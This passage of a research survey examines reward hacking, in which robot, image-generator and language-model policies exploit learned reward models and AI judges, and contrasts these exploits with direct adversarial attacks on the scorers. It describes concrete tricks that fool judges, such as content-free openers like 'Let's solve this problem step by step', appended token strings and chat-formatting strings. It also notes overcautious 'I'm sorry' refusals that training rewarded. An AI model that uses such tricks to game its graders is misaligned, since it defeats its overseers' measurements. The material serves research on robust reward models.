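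Policies can find another network's errors through their actions. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut, using only a vision-language model's judgments of success or failure as the reward. The reward increased during training, but the robot never completed the task. Such models often report success too early, for instance while the robot is still picking the object up. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the first model's instruction and tested each version on a few human demonstrations, weighting false successes a hundred times as heavily as missed ones. The new instructions led to better policies.

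In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 40 tasks. Robots started from random movements, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress. The robots reached at least 50 percent success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. In most failures, estimated progress was high but true success was low. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when an object was merely close to its goal. With a model that the researchers had trained as a judge, robots reached that threshold on 24 tasks, and failures came more often from scores that were too flat to learn from. Policies exploited a version trained only on videos of expert performance much more, presumably because it had seen few near misses. GPT-5 and the Gemini model have since had several successors, so current judges may do better.

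A policy can produce more false successes without exploiting its judge. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using the simulator's record of success to choose which attempts to learn from. A vision-language model also judged each attempt, but its verdicts did not affect training. The success rate rose from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. In some failures, the arm kept the cube in its gripper, hovering over the tray. The judge passed 31.1 percent of these failures without training and 50.0 percent with it.

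The remaining failures had shifted to a position where the judge usually missed them. When the cube hovered below the rim of the tray, the rim hid the gap beneath it from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovering cubes below the rim and none of 160 above it. These false successes still fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of all attempts, because the robot failed much less often. Someone who looked only at the share of failures that the judge passed would conclude that the policy had learned to fool it, even though the policy had never received a reward from the judge.

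### Which false successes grow with training

A researcher has to train the same policy on the true outcome and compare the results to show that a learned reward causes the false successes. *CriticHack* does this for a robot that should open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one. The table gives the starting rates and the percentage-point change after training on each reward.

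| | Correct drawer opened | Only the wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Trained on RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Trained on the true outcome | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The trainers would have seen nothing wrong, because the success rate rose with every reward and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little. Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, giving successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0 percent after training on the true outcome.

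Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent errors like this by training Robometer to assign no progress to videos paired with the wrong instruction. But those videos came from different tasks, so the network could apparently learn to recognize the kind of task without learning which object the instruction names.

The wrong drawer gained because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. When the penalty weight β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and the share of any type of outcome changes as follows:

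new share ≈ old share × (1 + (its average score − the overall average score)/β)

With β at 2, for example, wrong-drawer attempts would grow from 14.1 to about 16.1 percent and successes from 17.2 to about 20.0 percent, while the share of other failures would fall. Training can amplify an error that scores lower than a correct result, because the error only has to score higher than whatever it replaces, which early in training is mostly plain failure.

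Researchers can make this prediction before training, using only the starting policy's attempts. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the rule compared the scores of those two outcomes. It predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. The evidence covers only two tasks.

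Limiting the policy's outputs gave little protection. In one set of experiments, the researchers froze the robot's network and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer its movements. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 runs. The linear scorer in the first section was hard to exploit with twenty fixed patterns because those patterns were unrelated to its errors. The 24 sequences, however, came from a robot that already opened the wrong drawer fairly often, which was the error the reward model failed to penalize. A gentler penalty setting does not solve the problem either, because wrong-drawer attempts increased steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point.

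Changing the images did work. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, re-rendered the final frames and had Robometer score those instead. A robot that opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. Wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.9 points, success rose by 14.1, and the policies kept this advantage on the physical robot. The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world cannot use it.

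## What happens when the policy produces images or designs?

An image generator, unlike a robot, directly produces the picture that its reward model receives, and its trainer can even backpropagate the score's gradient into it. Of all trained policies, it is the most like an attacker who edits pixels. Generators trained against learned scorers develop exploits, sometimes within a few hundred updates, but most are easy to see, such as garish colors, nearly the same picture every time, or people with extra limbs. Researchers have not reported generators producing the faint pixel patterns that fool image classifiers, although few seem to have looked.

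### Policy gradient on the denoising steps

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of small steps, often 50, following a text prompt. At each step, a neural network predicts a slightly cleaner picture and the sampler adds a little fresh noise, so the next picture is a draw from a Gaussian centered on the network's prediction.

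A policy gradient needs the probability of each output, and nobody can compute that exactly for a finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by treating every denoising step as a separate action, whose probability is easy to compute. Let x₀ be the finished image, xₜ the picture with t steps left, and r the score. Their method, DDPO, follows

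∇(expected score) = E[ r(x₀) · sum over steps of ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ]

The update moves toward the random noise that happened to go into high-scoring images, as in the Gaussian attack on pixels, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels of one image.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with 256 images per update and no KL penalty. One of their scores came from an aesthetic predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images. During training, the generator's animal images changed from realistic pictures to artistic drawings. This may not count as an exploit, because the highest-rated images were mostly artwork and the prompts contained only the name of an animal.

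In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and a second model scored how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to exploit this score by writing the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The vision-language model treated the lettering as evidence of six turtles, so the score rose although the count was wrong.

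The third kind of reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression. Rewarding large files produced sharp edges and fine noise at first, and eventually images with no recognizable content. File size is a fixed calculation and noise does compress badly, so the noise was not an adversarial input. But the result shows that an optimizer given only the score can drive a pretrained generator to noise if the score keeps rising.

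Shared weights can also help a policy get past the probability barrier. The starting policy never produced an image of "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on this prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce. The policy improved on the prompt because training on other animals and activities carried over.

Overoptimization began fairly early for some prompts. In one test, Black and colleagues used a preference model called ImageReward as the training objective and the aesthetic predictor as an independent check. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score started to drop within 25,000 scored images. They did not consider the overoptimization severe, and they chose by hand the last version of each model before it deteriorated and used it for their example pictures.

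### Passing the gradient through the generator

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses the derivative that DDPO ignores. Its method, DRaFT, generates an image, scores it, and computes how the score would change with each pixel, just as a gradient attacker does. It then carries this gradient back through the generator to find which weight changes would change the pixels in ways that raise the score. If no weight change can produce a certain pixel pattern, the part of the gradient pointing toward that pattern has no effect.

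Carrying the gradient back through all 50 steps worked badly because the gradients became too large. On HPSv2, a scorer trained on human preferences, the original generator averaged 0.270. Training through all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. A refinement that adds noise to the finished image and repeats the last step, to average out some of the randomness, reached 0.354.

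DRaFT improved aesthetic predictor scores more than 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning. The images got better at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. The collapse still happened when Clark and colleagues switched off a random 95 percent of the predictor's units during training. When they also rewarded differences between images, variety increased but the aesthetic score fell.

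The policy can collapse even if the scorer judges each image perfectly. The aesthetic predictor scores one image at a time, so nothing in the objective rewards variety. As the weight on the KL penalty approaches zero, the optimal policy shifts all its probability to the highest-scoring images.

However, part of the gain in score was specific to the scorer. When Clark and colleagues trained on a different preference model, PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose only about a fifth as much as when they trained on HPSv2. When they used PickScore to check models trained on HPSv2, shrinking the learned weight changes after training reduced this overfitting better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

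Clark and colleagues' most informative experiment for comparison with pixel attacks used an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the scorer. The prompt named one animal, such as a mouse, and the reward was the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The generator produced mice, dogs and bears with cat-like textures and mostly unchanged shapes, rather than invisible pixel changes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's reliance on texture over shape. Training had found a real flaw, but a broad and visible one. They give example images but don't measure how often the classifier was fooled, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the flaw could be exploited.

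The design of the generator probably explains some of this. Stable Diffusion's denoising network works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder expands into 786,432 pixel values. Both research groups left the decoder frozen, so most pixel patterns were unavailable however long they trained. But the decoder can still produce noisy pictures. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images that compress badly and trained for too long, their images also developed strong fine texture and lost recognizable content, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

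### Newer generators and scorers

Generators and reward models have both improved since 2023, but the exploits look much the same. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images from discrete tokens much as a language model generates text. They tested four rewards: a human-preference scorer, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and a combination of the first two. The preference scorer led to oversaturated colors, and the quality measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and the vision-language model led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. All four rewards produced distorted or duplicated objects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

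To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such defects and one that did not, and tested eight existing scorers on them. Each scorer gave the intact image the higher score in between 39 and 68 percent of pairs, counting a tie as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the vision-language judge did so in 149. The preference scorer scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is close to chance.

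These scorers mostly fail to penalize defects rather than reward them, so training can let defects accumulate while it increases something else, such as vivid color. In a pixel attack, by contrast, the optimizer finds the error because the error itself raises the score. The policies also improved in some respects, with all the trained generators scoring higher for realism than the original on a separate benchmark (0.41 to 0.49 against 0.355). Adding a scorer that checks for defects raised the realism scores further, to between 0.555 and 0.577.

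Video generators have similar problems. *CoRe* (2026) reports that a video generator can leave the region where a fixed reward model is accurate within a few hundred updates and settle where scores are uniformly high but no longer reflect quality. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a video model that learned to exploit a vision-language model that judged whether it had solved a maze. Learning was stable with rule-based rewards that gave credit for partial progress along the correct path. *Wan-R1* concludes that learned rewards are more vulnerable for video than for text because video is continuous and has so many dimensions. This is plausible, but a maze experiment on video can't establish it. Hong and colleagues also found plenty of exploitation in a generator with discrete outputs.

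Some generators do produce noisy images, but the noise comes from the sampler. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of reinforcement learning methods, describes an analysis of samplers that add a lot of randomness at each step. These samplers leave noise in the finished images, which a reward model may score as fine texture, so training could reinforce it. The noise is broad graininess rather than a pattern tuned to the reward model pixel by pixel.

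*SoliReward* (2025) reports that enlarging a video reward model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters brought larger gains than enlarging it further to 14 billion.

### Errors among natural-looking images

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, found that searching within a generator of natural-looking images easily turns up images that a good classifier gets wrong. They trained a generator to turn a random vector z and a label into an image, then held it fixed. To attack a classifier, they chose a label, such as the digit 3, and used gradients to adjust z until the classifier gave the wrong answer. The search objective had two further terms. One kept z near a random starting point so that the results varied, and the other kept a second classifier confident that the image still showed a 3.

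One target classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8 percent of images. It misclassified every image the search produced, and human judges agreed with the intended label on 88.8 percent of them. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only small changes to existing images. Another target was trained on attacked images, and the best published pixel attack succeeded against it only 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the generator's images.

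When people saw one of the images next to a real one, they picked out the synthetic image 77 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For pixel attacks strong enough to fool the same classifiers about as often, they picked out the attacked image 88 to 93 percent of the time.

Song and colleagues explain the errors with the same linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used for pixels. If the score is roughly linear in z, small changes to many components of z add up. The generator limits how much a change of a given size can raise the score. If it can vary a picture in only 100 independent directions, all unrelated to the weights of the linear scorer with 10,000 inputs, then by the square-root rule these directions capture about √(100/10,000), or a tenth, of the available gain. A change of the same overall size then raises the score by about 1 instead of 10.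 But two natural pictures of a 3 can differ in most of their pixels, so the attacker can make up the loss with a change ten times as large.

The errors inside a generator's range seem to be different in kind from those that pixel attacks find. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a set of letter images by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they could find the nearest legitimate image to any attacked one. For ordinary pixel attacks, this was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved almost at right angles to the set of legitimate images, in a direction that no change of font, position or angle could produce.

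Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to legitimate images or, for real data, to images a learned generator could produce. They still found errors, but these were significantly harder to find and usually required larger pixel changes. On handwritten characters, for example, the attack removed the tail of an 8. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, these errors became rarer along with ordinary test errors, while pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before.

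This is fairly good news for reward models, because better data should reduce the errors that a generator can reach. But high test accuracy alone is not enough. The classifier trained on attacked images was 98.4 percent accurate on ordinary test digits, yet Song and colleagues still found errors for nearly every digit they tried.

### Optimizing a design directly

Engineers sometimes optimize against a learned predictor without any generator. They train a network on records of past designs to predict how well a design will work, then change the design to raise the prediction. They cannot test new designs along the way. In one standard task, a design is a list of 60 numbers that describe the body of a four-legged simulated robot, and the goal is to make it run as fast as possible. The predictor learns from 25,009 designs, and a simulator then measures how well the proposed designs work.

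The simplest method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly replaces the design x with x + η∇f(x), where f is the predictor and η a small step size. Suppose a design consists of two numbers, the second is zero in every record, and the predictor is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The records determine w₁ but not w₂, which keeps its random initial value. Each step raises the prediction by η(w₁² + w₂²), and the ηw₂² part corresponds to no known improvement. After many steps, the second number is far from any value in the records, and the prediction is useless.

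*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true performance of the median design, averaged over eight runs. REINFORCE, the policy gradient method, uses only the predictor's scores. MINs train a generative model on the records to propose designs for a requested level of performance.

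| Task | Best design in the records | Gradient ascent | REINFORCE | MINs | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot "Ant" | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| Four-legged robot "D'Kitty" | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.356 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.463 | 0.336 | 0.386 |

On the Ant task, gradient ascent started from good known designs and made them much worse. The best of its 128 proposals scored only 0.293. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped only a little, with a median of 0.187. In other tasks where progress was tracked, gradient ascent overoptimized, with true performance first rising and then falling as it took more steps.

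Trabucco and colleagues propose the conservative model. During training, they attack the current predictor with 50 steps of gradient ascent to find designs that it may overrate. They then train it to lower its predictions on those designs and raise them on the recorded designs, while still fitting the measured results. They also take 50 steps when they optimize the final design, so that the search stays in the region where this correction applies.

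The superconductor task is an exception. A design there is a mixture of elements described by 86 numbers, and the goal is to raise the temperature below which the material superconducts. Plain gradient ascent beat every recorded material available to the method, and more cautious methods did worse. However, nobody made these materials. According to *Design-Bench* (2022), which introduced the tasks, the "true" result comes from a second learned model trained on more data. If the two models share errors, ascent could score well by exploiting them. Alternatively, the predictor may be more accurate for this task than for the others.

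Researchers still use these tasks. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) tests a new method on both robots and compares it with methods including plain gradient ascent and the conservative model.

### Gradients or the generator's limits?

The generator's limits seem to matter more than access to gradients for which flaws turn up, while access to gradients mainly determines how quickly they do. The robot tasks give the clearest comparison, because nothing there kept REINFORCE or gradient ascent near realistic designs. REINFORCE, without gradients, did as badly as gradient ascent on the Ant and worse on the D'Kitty. MINs, which learned what real designs look like, did far better on both. The classifier experiment by Clark and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since they had full access to the gradient and still got cat-like fur instead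 of invisible noise.

Hong and colleagues, however, cite earlier work suggesting that generators trained with reward gradients are more prone to exploits than those trained by reinforcement learning, and *CoRe* cites research that attributes exploits to sharp reward gradients. Faster optimization could explain much of the difference, because a gradient-based run optimizes the learned reward further in the same number of updates. A fair test would train the same generator both ways until the learned scores matched, then ask people to judge the images. None of these studies seems to have done that.

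The limits also depend on what training can change. Song and colleagues searched a fixed generator, so the set of images they could find did not change. Training changes the generator's weights and can therefore change which images it can produce, as it did when the reward for large files turned images of animals into noise. In Stable Diffusion, a frozen decoder still blocks most pixel patterns. A language model has no such decoder and can in principle output any string of tokens.

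## Do direct attacks and reinforcement learning find the same flaws in language reward models?

Direct attacks and reinforcement learning often find different flaws, though researchers have tried both on the same scorer in only a few cases. Reinforcement learning exploited one scorer within a hundred steps, even though that scorer withstood a direct search for high-scoring text. Attack strings fooled another scorer almost every time, but reinforcement learning did not exploit it. Direct attacks mostly find strings to add to an answer or submit in place of one, while policies mostly learn to write very little or to exaggerate a style that already scores well.

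### How a gradient attack edits text

An attacker can't change a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes, slightly as they could a pixel. They can only replace it with a different token. Gradients are still useful to the attacker because a reward model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and every later calculation is as smooth as in an image classifier. The attacker can therefore compute the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding at each position.

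Call that derivative g. The estimated effect of replacing one token with another at that position is

change in score ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · g.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient g at every position, and simple multiplication then gives an estimate of the effect of every possible swap. A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 3.2 million possible swaps.

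The estimates are rough because the formula assumes the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. That is reasonable for a tiny step, but a swap is a large one. The formula might predict a gain of 2 points for one word and 1.5 for another when the real gains are 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to pick a few hundred promising swaps, runs them through the reward model, keeps the edits that score highest, and repeats the process from there.

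In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trace this method from HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that gets chatbots to produce harmful text. They ran HotFlip against a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each attack started from a response that a benchmark marked as worse and aimed to raise its score above the better response's. The search tested 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps. It succeeded on 95.3 percent of 300 responses and took 94 steps on average, or about 24,000 scored texts.

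Two searches without gradients did about as well. Random typos and word shuffles, filtered by the score, succeeded on 93.3 percent of the responses. Swapping in words that a second language model predicted as plausible in context succeeded on 99.3 percent and took about half as many steps as HotFlip. The test doesn't check whether the edits improved the responses, though dozens of forced swaps seem unlikely to have done so. Gradients apparently help much less on text than on images, where they save an attacker thousands of queries.

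### Phrases that raise any score

One of the earliest attacks on language-model judges also used no gradients. Raina, Liusie and Gales (*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, 2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the grade of any text when added to the end. They tried each word in a vocabulary, kept the one that raised the average grade most on a few dozen sample texts, and then searched for the next word in the same way. They also tried GCG, which does use gradients, but it worked less well. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless list the word-by-word search among the gradient methods.

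Raina and colleagues searched for phrases that raise the grades given by a small judge with 3 billion parameters, then used those phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and ChatGPT. The phrases could make these larger models give the maximum grade whatever the quality of the text, and five tokens were enough to raise grades sharply. Judges that compare two texts were harder to fool than judges that give a grade.

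Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defenses on 10 judge models and found no model family that was consistently robust. Its standard attacks had only limited success against PAI-Judge, a judging system in practical use.

A phrase that works on every text would suit a policy well, but the policy would first have to write it.

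### Two scorers attacked both ways

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Reward Under Attack*. They attacked Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. These are process reward models, which score a mathematical solution step by step instead of as a whole. Skywork estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen is meant to find the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

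For the direct attack, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition, and searched for one sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the solutions' average score. The search represented each position as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary instead of swapping tokens, so the gradient could adjust the weights smoothly. A growing penalty on spread-out mixtures pushed each position toward a single token. The researchers then added the finished sequence to eight solutions to 2025 problems that the search had not used.

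| Scorer | 2024 problems, no added tokens | 2024 problems, 100 added tokens | 2025 problems, no added tokens | 2025 problems, 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack defeated the small Skywork model completely, and the same tokens worked on new problems. These were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's score hardly changed, and Qwen's fell even though the search was meant to raise it.

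On the small Skywork model, 50 tokens raised the score to 0.576, while a single token raised it only to 0.289. In a separate test, the researchers optimized one free vector that did not have to match any token's embedding, and the score rose substantially. The model therefore has a weakness that one vector can exploit but no single token can, so having to use real words removes some attacks on text, much as printing a photograph removes some pixel attacks.

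The researchers then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using GRPO with the scorer's output as the only reward. The scorer was the small Skywork model in one run and Qwen in the other. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With Qwen, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered every one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

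So Qwen, which the gradient search could not fool at all, was the scorer that reinforcement learning fooled faster and more completely. Qwen had also done better on a simpler test. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the score it gave dropped by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for the larger Skywork model.

### Why the empty sentence scored 1.0

The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no mistake, and Qwen's network is arguably right to pass it. The error is using "no mistake so far" as the goal. When the lowest-scoring step sets the score, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. If each step of an honest attempt had a 90 percent chance of passing, a ten-step solution would pass every step only 35 percent of the time, while a single step that asserts nothing would always pass.

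The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it could add tokens to a flawed solution but not delete the solution. The bad step stayed in the text and kept the lowest step score down, so added tokens could help only by changing that step's score. This is why the researchers put the tokens for Qwen between the question and the solution, and those for Skywork at the end. The policy could write any text, including almost none. Much of the difference between the two results on Qwen therefore comes from what each search could submit rather than from gradients as such.

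### How much of Skywork's gain was style

When trained against Skywork, the policy kept writing solutions, which became elaborate without becoming correct. To measure how much of the reward came from wording alone, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 43 percent of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

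The researchers call the other 57 percent the content component, but it can hardly be better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. It probably includes habits that survive rewording, such as the number of steps or the layout of a solution. The 43 percent is best read as the share of the gain that depends on exact phrasing, and the share that came from exploiting the scorer is probably much larger. However, careless rephrasing could also introduce errors that lower the score, which would inflate the 43 percent.

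Rewording normally changes these scorers' outputs very little. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, it changed the larger Skywork model's score by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The comparison is inexact because it involves two sizes of Skywork, but it suggests that a scorer barely affected by style in ordinary text may be more sensitive to it in text that training has shaped to score well.

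The study is small. The gradient search used eight solutions and the transfer test another eight, and Qwen's average score with no attack was 0.658 on the first set and 0.287 on the second, so results can vary widely between sets of eight. The only policy was small and could almost never solve the competition problems it trained on, so honest work brought too little reward to compete with the exploits. The researchers also never trained a policy against the larger Skywork model, which had resisted the direct attack fairly well. With only two scorers tested both ways, the study shows that resistance to one search doesn't guarantee resistance to the other, but not how often the two results differ.

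### A flaw that surfaced in a failed training run

A policy had found nearly the same sentence a year earlier. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on questions with known answers, using a language model to compare each response to the reference answer. In one run that collapsed, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

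The two scorers had little in common, since one checked a response against a reference answer and the other checked the steps of a solution without a reference. The shared element is more likely the policy, because chat models often begin a solution with a line like this. The policy only has to stop there to turn the line into an exploit. If a policy opened one response in five this way and stopped right after the opener once in 500 times, the exploit would start at a rate of one in 2,500. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, that is about the lowest starting rate from which an exploit could come to dominate a 1,000-step run.

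Zhao and colleagues then used this accidental finding to attack judges directly. They tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
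| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Phrases with similar meanings also worked. "Mental process", which nobody had seen a policy write, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The models tested all have newer versions now, and current judges may do better.

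Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters graded well and made fairly few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion made more. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the school problems, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

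Giving the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, nearly eliminated the flaw in mathematics. The 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the school problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder ones, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions. One possible explanation is that a judge given the question works out the answer itself and then credits the response with it.

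To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one down to its first sentence, labeled the result wrong, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. Judges trained on the mixture accepted the ten empty responses less than 1 percent of the time on average, although none of the ten was in the training data. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this flaw as particularly dangerous in reinforcement learning, because the policy found it without help.

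### Apologies, refusals and long answers

Exploits in ordinary chat training tend to look like exaggerated politeness. In an example from January 2026, the reward model mentioned in the first section overrated apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that the policy learned this and kept apologizing for the extra reward until training collapsed. The paper gives only this one example and no rates, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

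*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives similar examples. Some are refusals that begin "I'm sorry" and are far more cautious than the request warranted. Others are overlong answers about Christmas traditions or cactus care.

A token search would be unlikely to stop at any of these habits, because it keeps whichever edit raises the score most, even if the result is a bizarre string. A policy, by contrast, can only build on what it already writes. However, nobody seems to have run a direct attack on the reward models in these two papers, so it is unknown whether a search that favored likely words would also have found "sorry".

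### Judges that pass one test and fail the other

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) presents a direct attack designed to imitate what a policy might write. Li and colleagues object that gradient searches produce strings with a perplexity in the millions. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives each token, so a perplexity of ten means a typical token had a chance of about one in ten. A policy would never sample strings this improbable, or the one that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling.

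Their search starts from likely text instead and uses no gradients. It gives a model a question and a cue for the solution, collects the most probable continuations of up to seven tokens, submits each one as a complete answer, and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". The researchers ran it on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90 percent of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge.

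They also trained a policy with half a billion parameters against several judges, without showing it any of the strings. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of them. The table combines their results with those of Tiwari and colleagues.

| Scorer | Study | Direct attack | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | Tiwari and colleagues | Raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95 | Exploited |
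| Qwen process reward model | Tiwari and colleagues | Failed | Exploited within 100 steps |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | Li and colleagues | Fooled on every question | Collapsed in 8 of 20 runs |
| Omni-Judge | Li and colleagues | Fooled on 49 to 99 percent of questions | Did not collapse |
| General-verifier | Li and colleagues | Fooled on 0 to 4 percent of questions | Collapsed in 5 of 5 runs |

Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, is the only one of the five that the direct attack fooled but reinforcement learning did not. The strings that worked best against it imitate the formatting that separates speakers in a chat. Those strings came from other models, and the small policy never wrote them. It wrote empty, garbled and ordinary wrong answers, all of which Omni-Judge rejected.

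A string's low perplexity is only weak evidence that a policy could plausibly produce it, because its probability also depends on its length. The strings have perplexities between 1 and 100 under the model that generated them. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of about one in 100 trillion, while a two-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in 100. Training could easily find the two-token string but not the seven-token one, and a different model may give either string a very different probability.

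General-verifier had the opposite result. In training, the policy sent it solutions that broke off before reaching an answer. The verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and in that reasoning it made up the missing answer and approved the response. A search over strings of at most seven tokens would not find this flaw, because these unfinished solutions are long and look ordinary.

General-verifier's resistance to direct attack may be narrower than the table suggests. Li and colleagues tried strings that had worked on other models instead of running their search on it. When they wrote ten strings that copied the layout of its prompt, at least one fooled it on 32 of 100 mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues found that a verifier of the same name accepted a single blank space on 66.8 percent of the problems in one mathematics set, while Li and colleagues found that the ten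 empty responses almost never worked on theirs. The two papers credit the verifier to different sources, so they may have tested different models or used different prompts.

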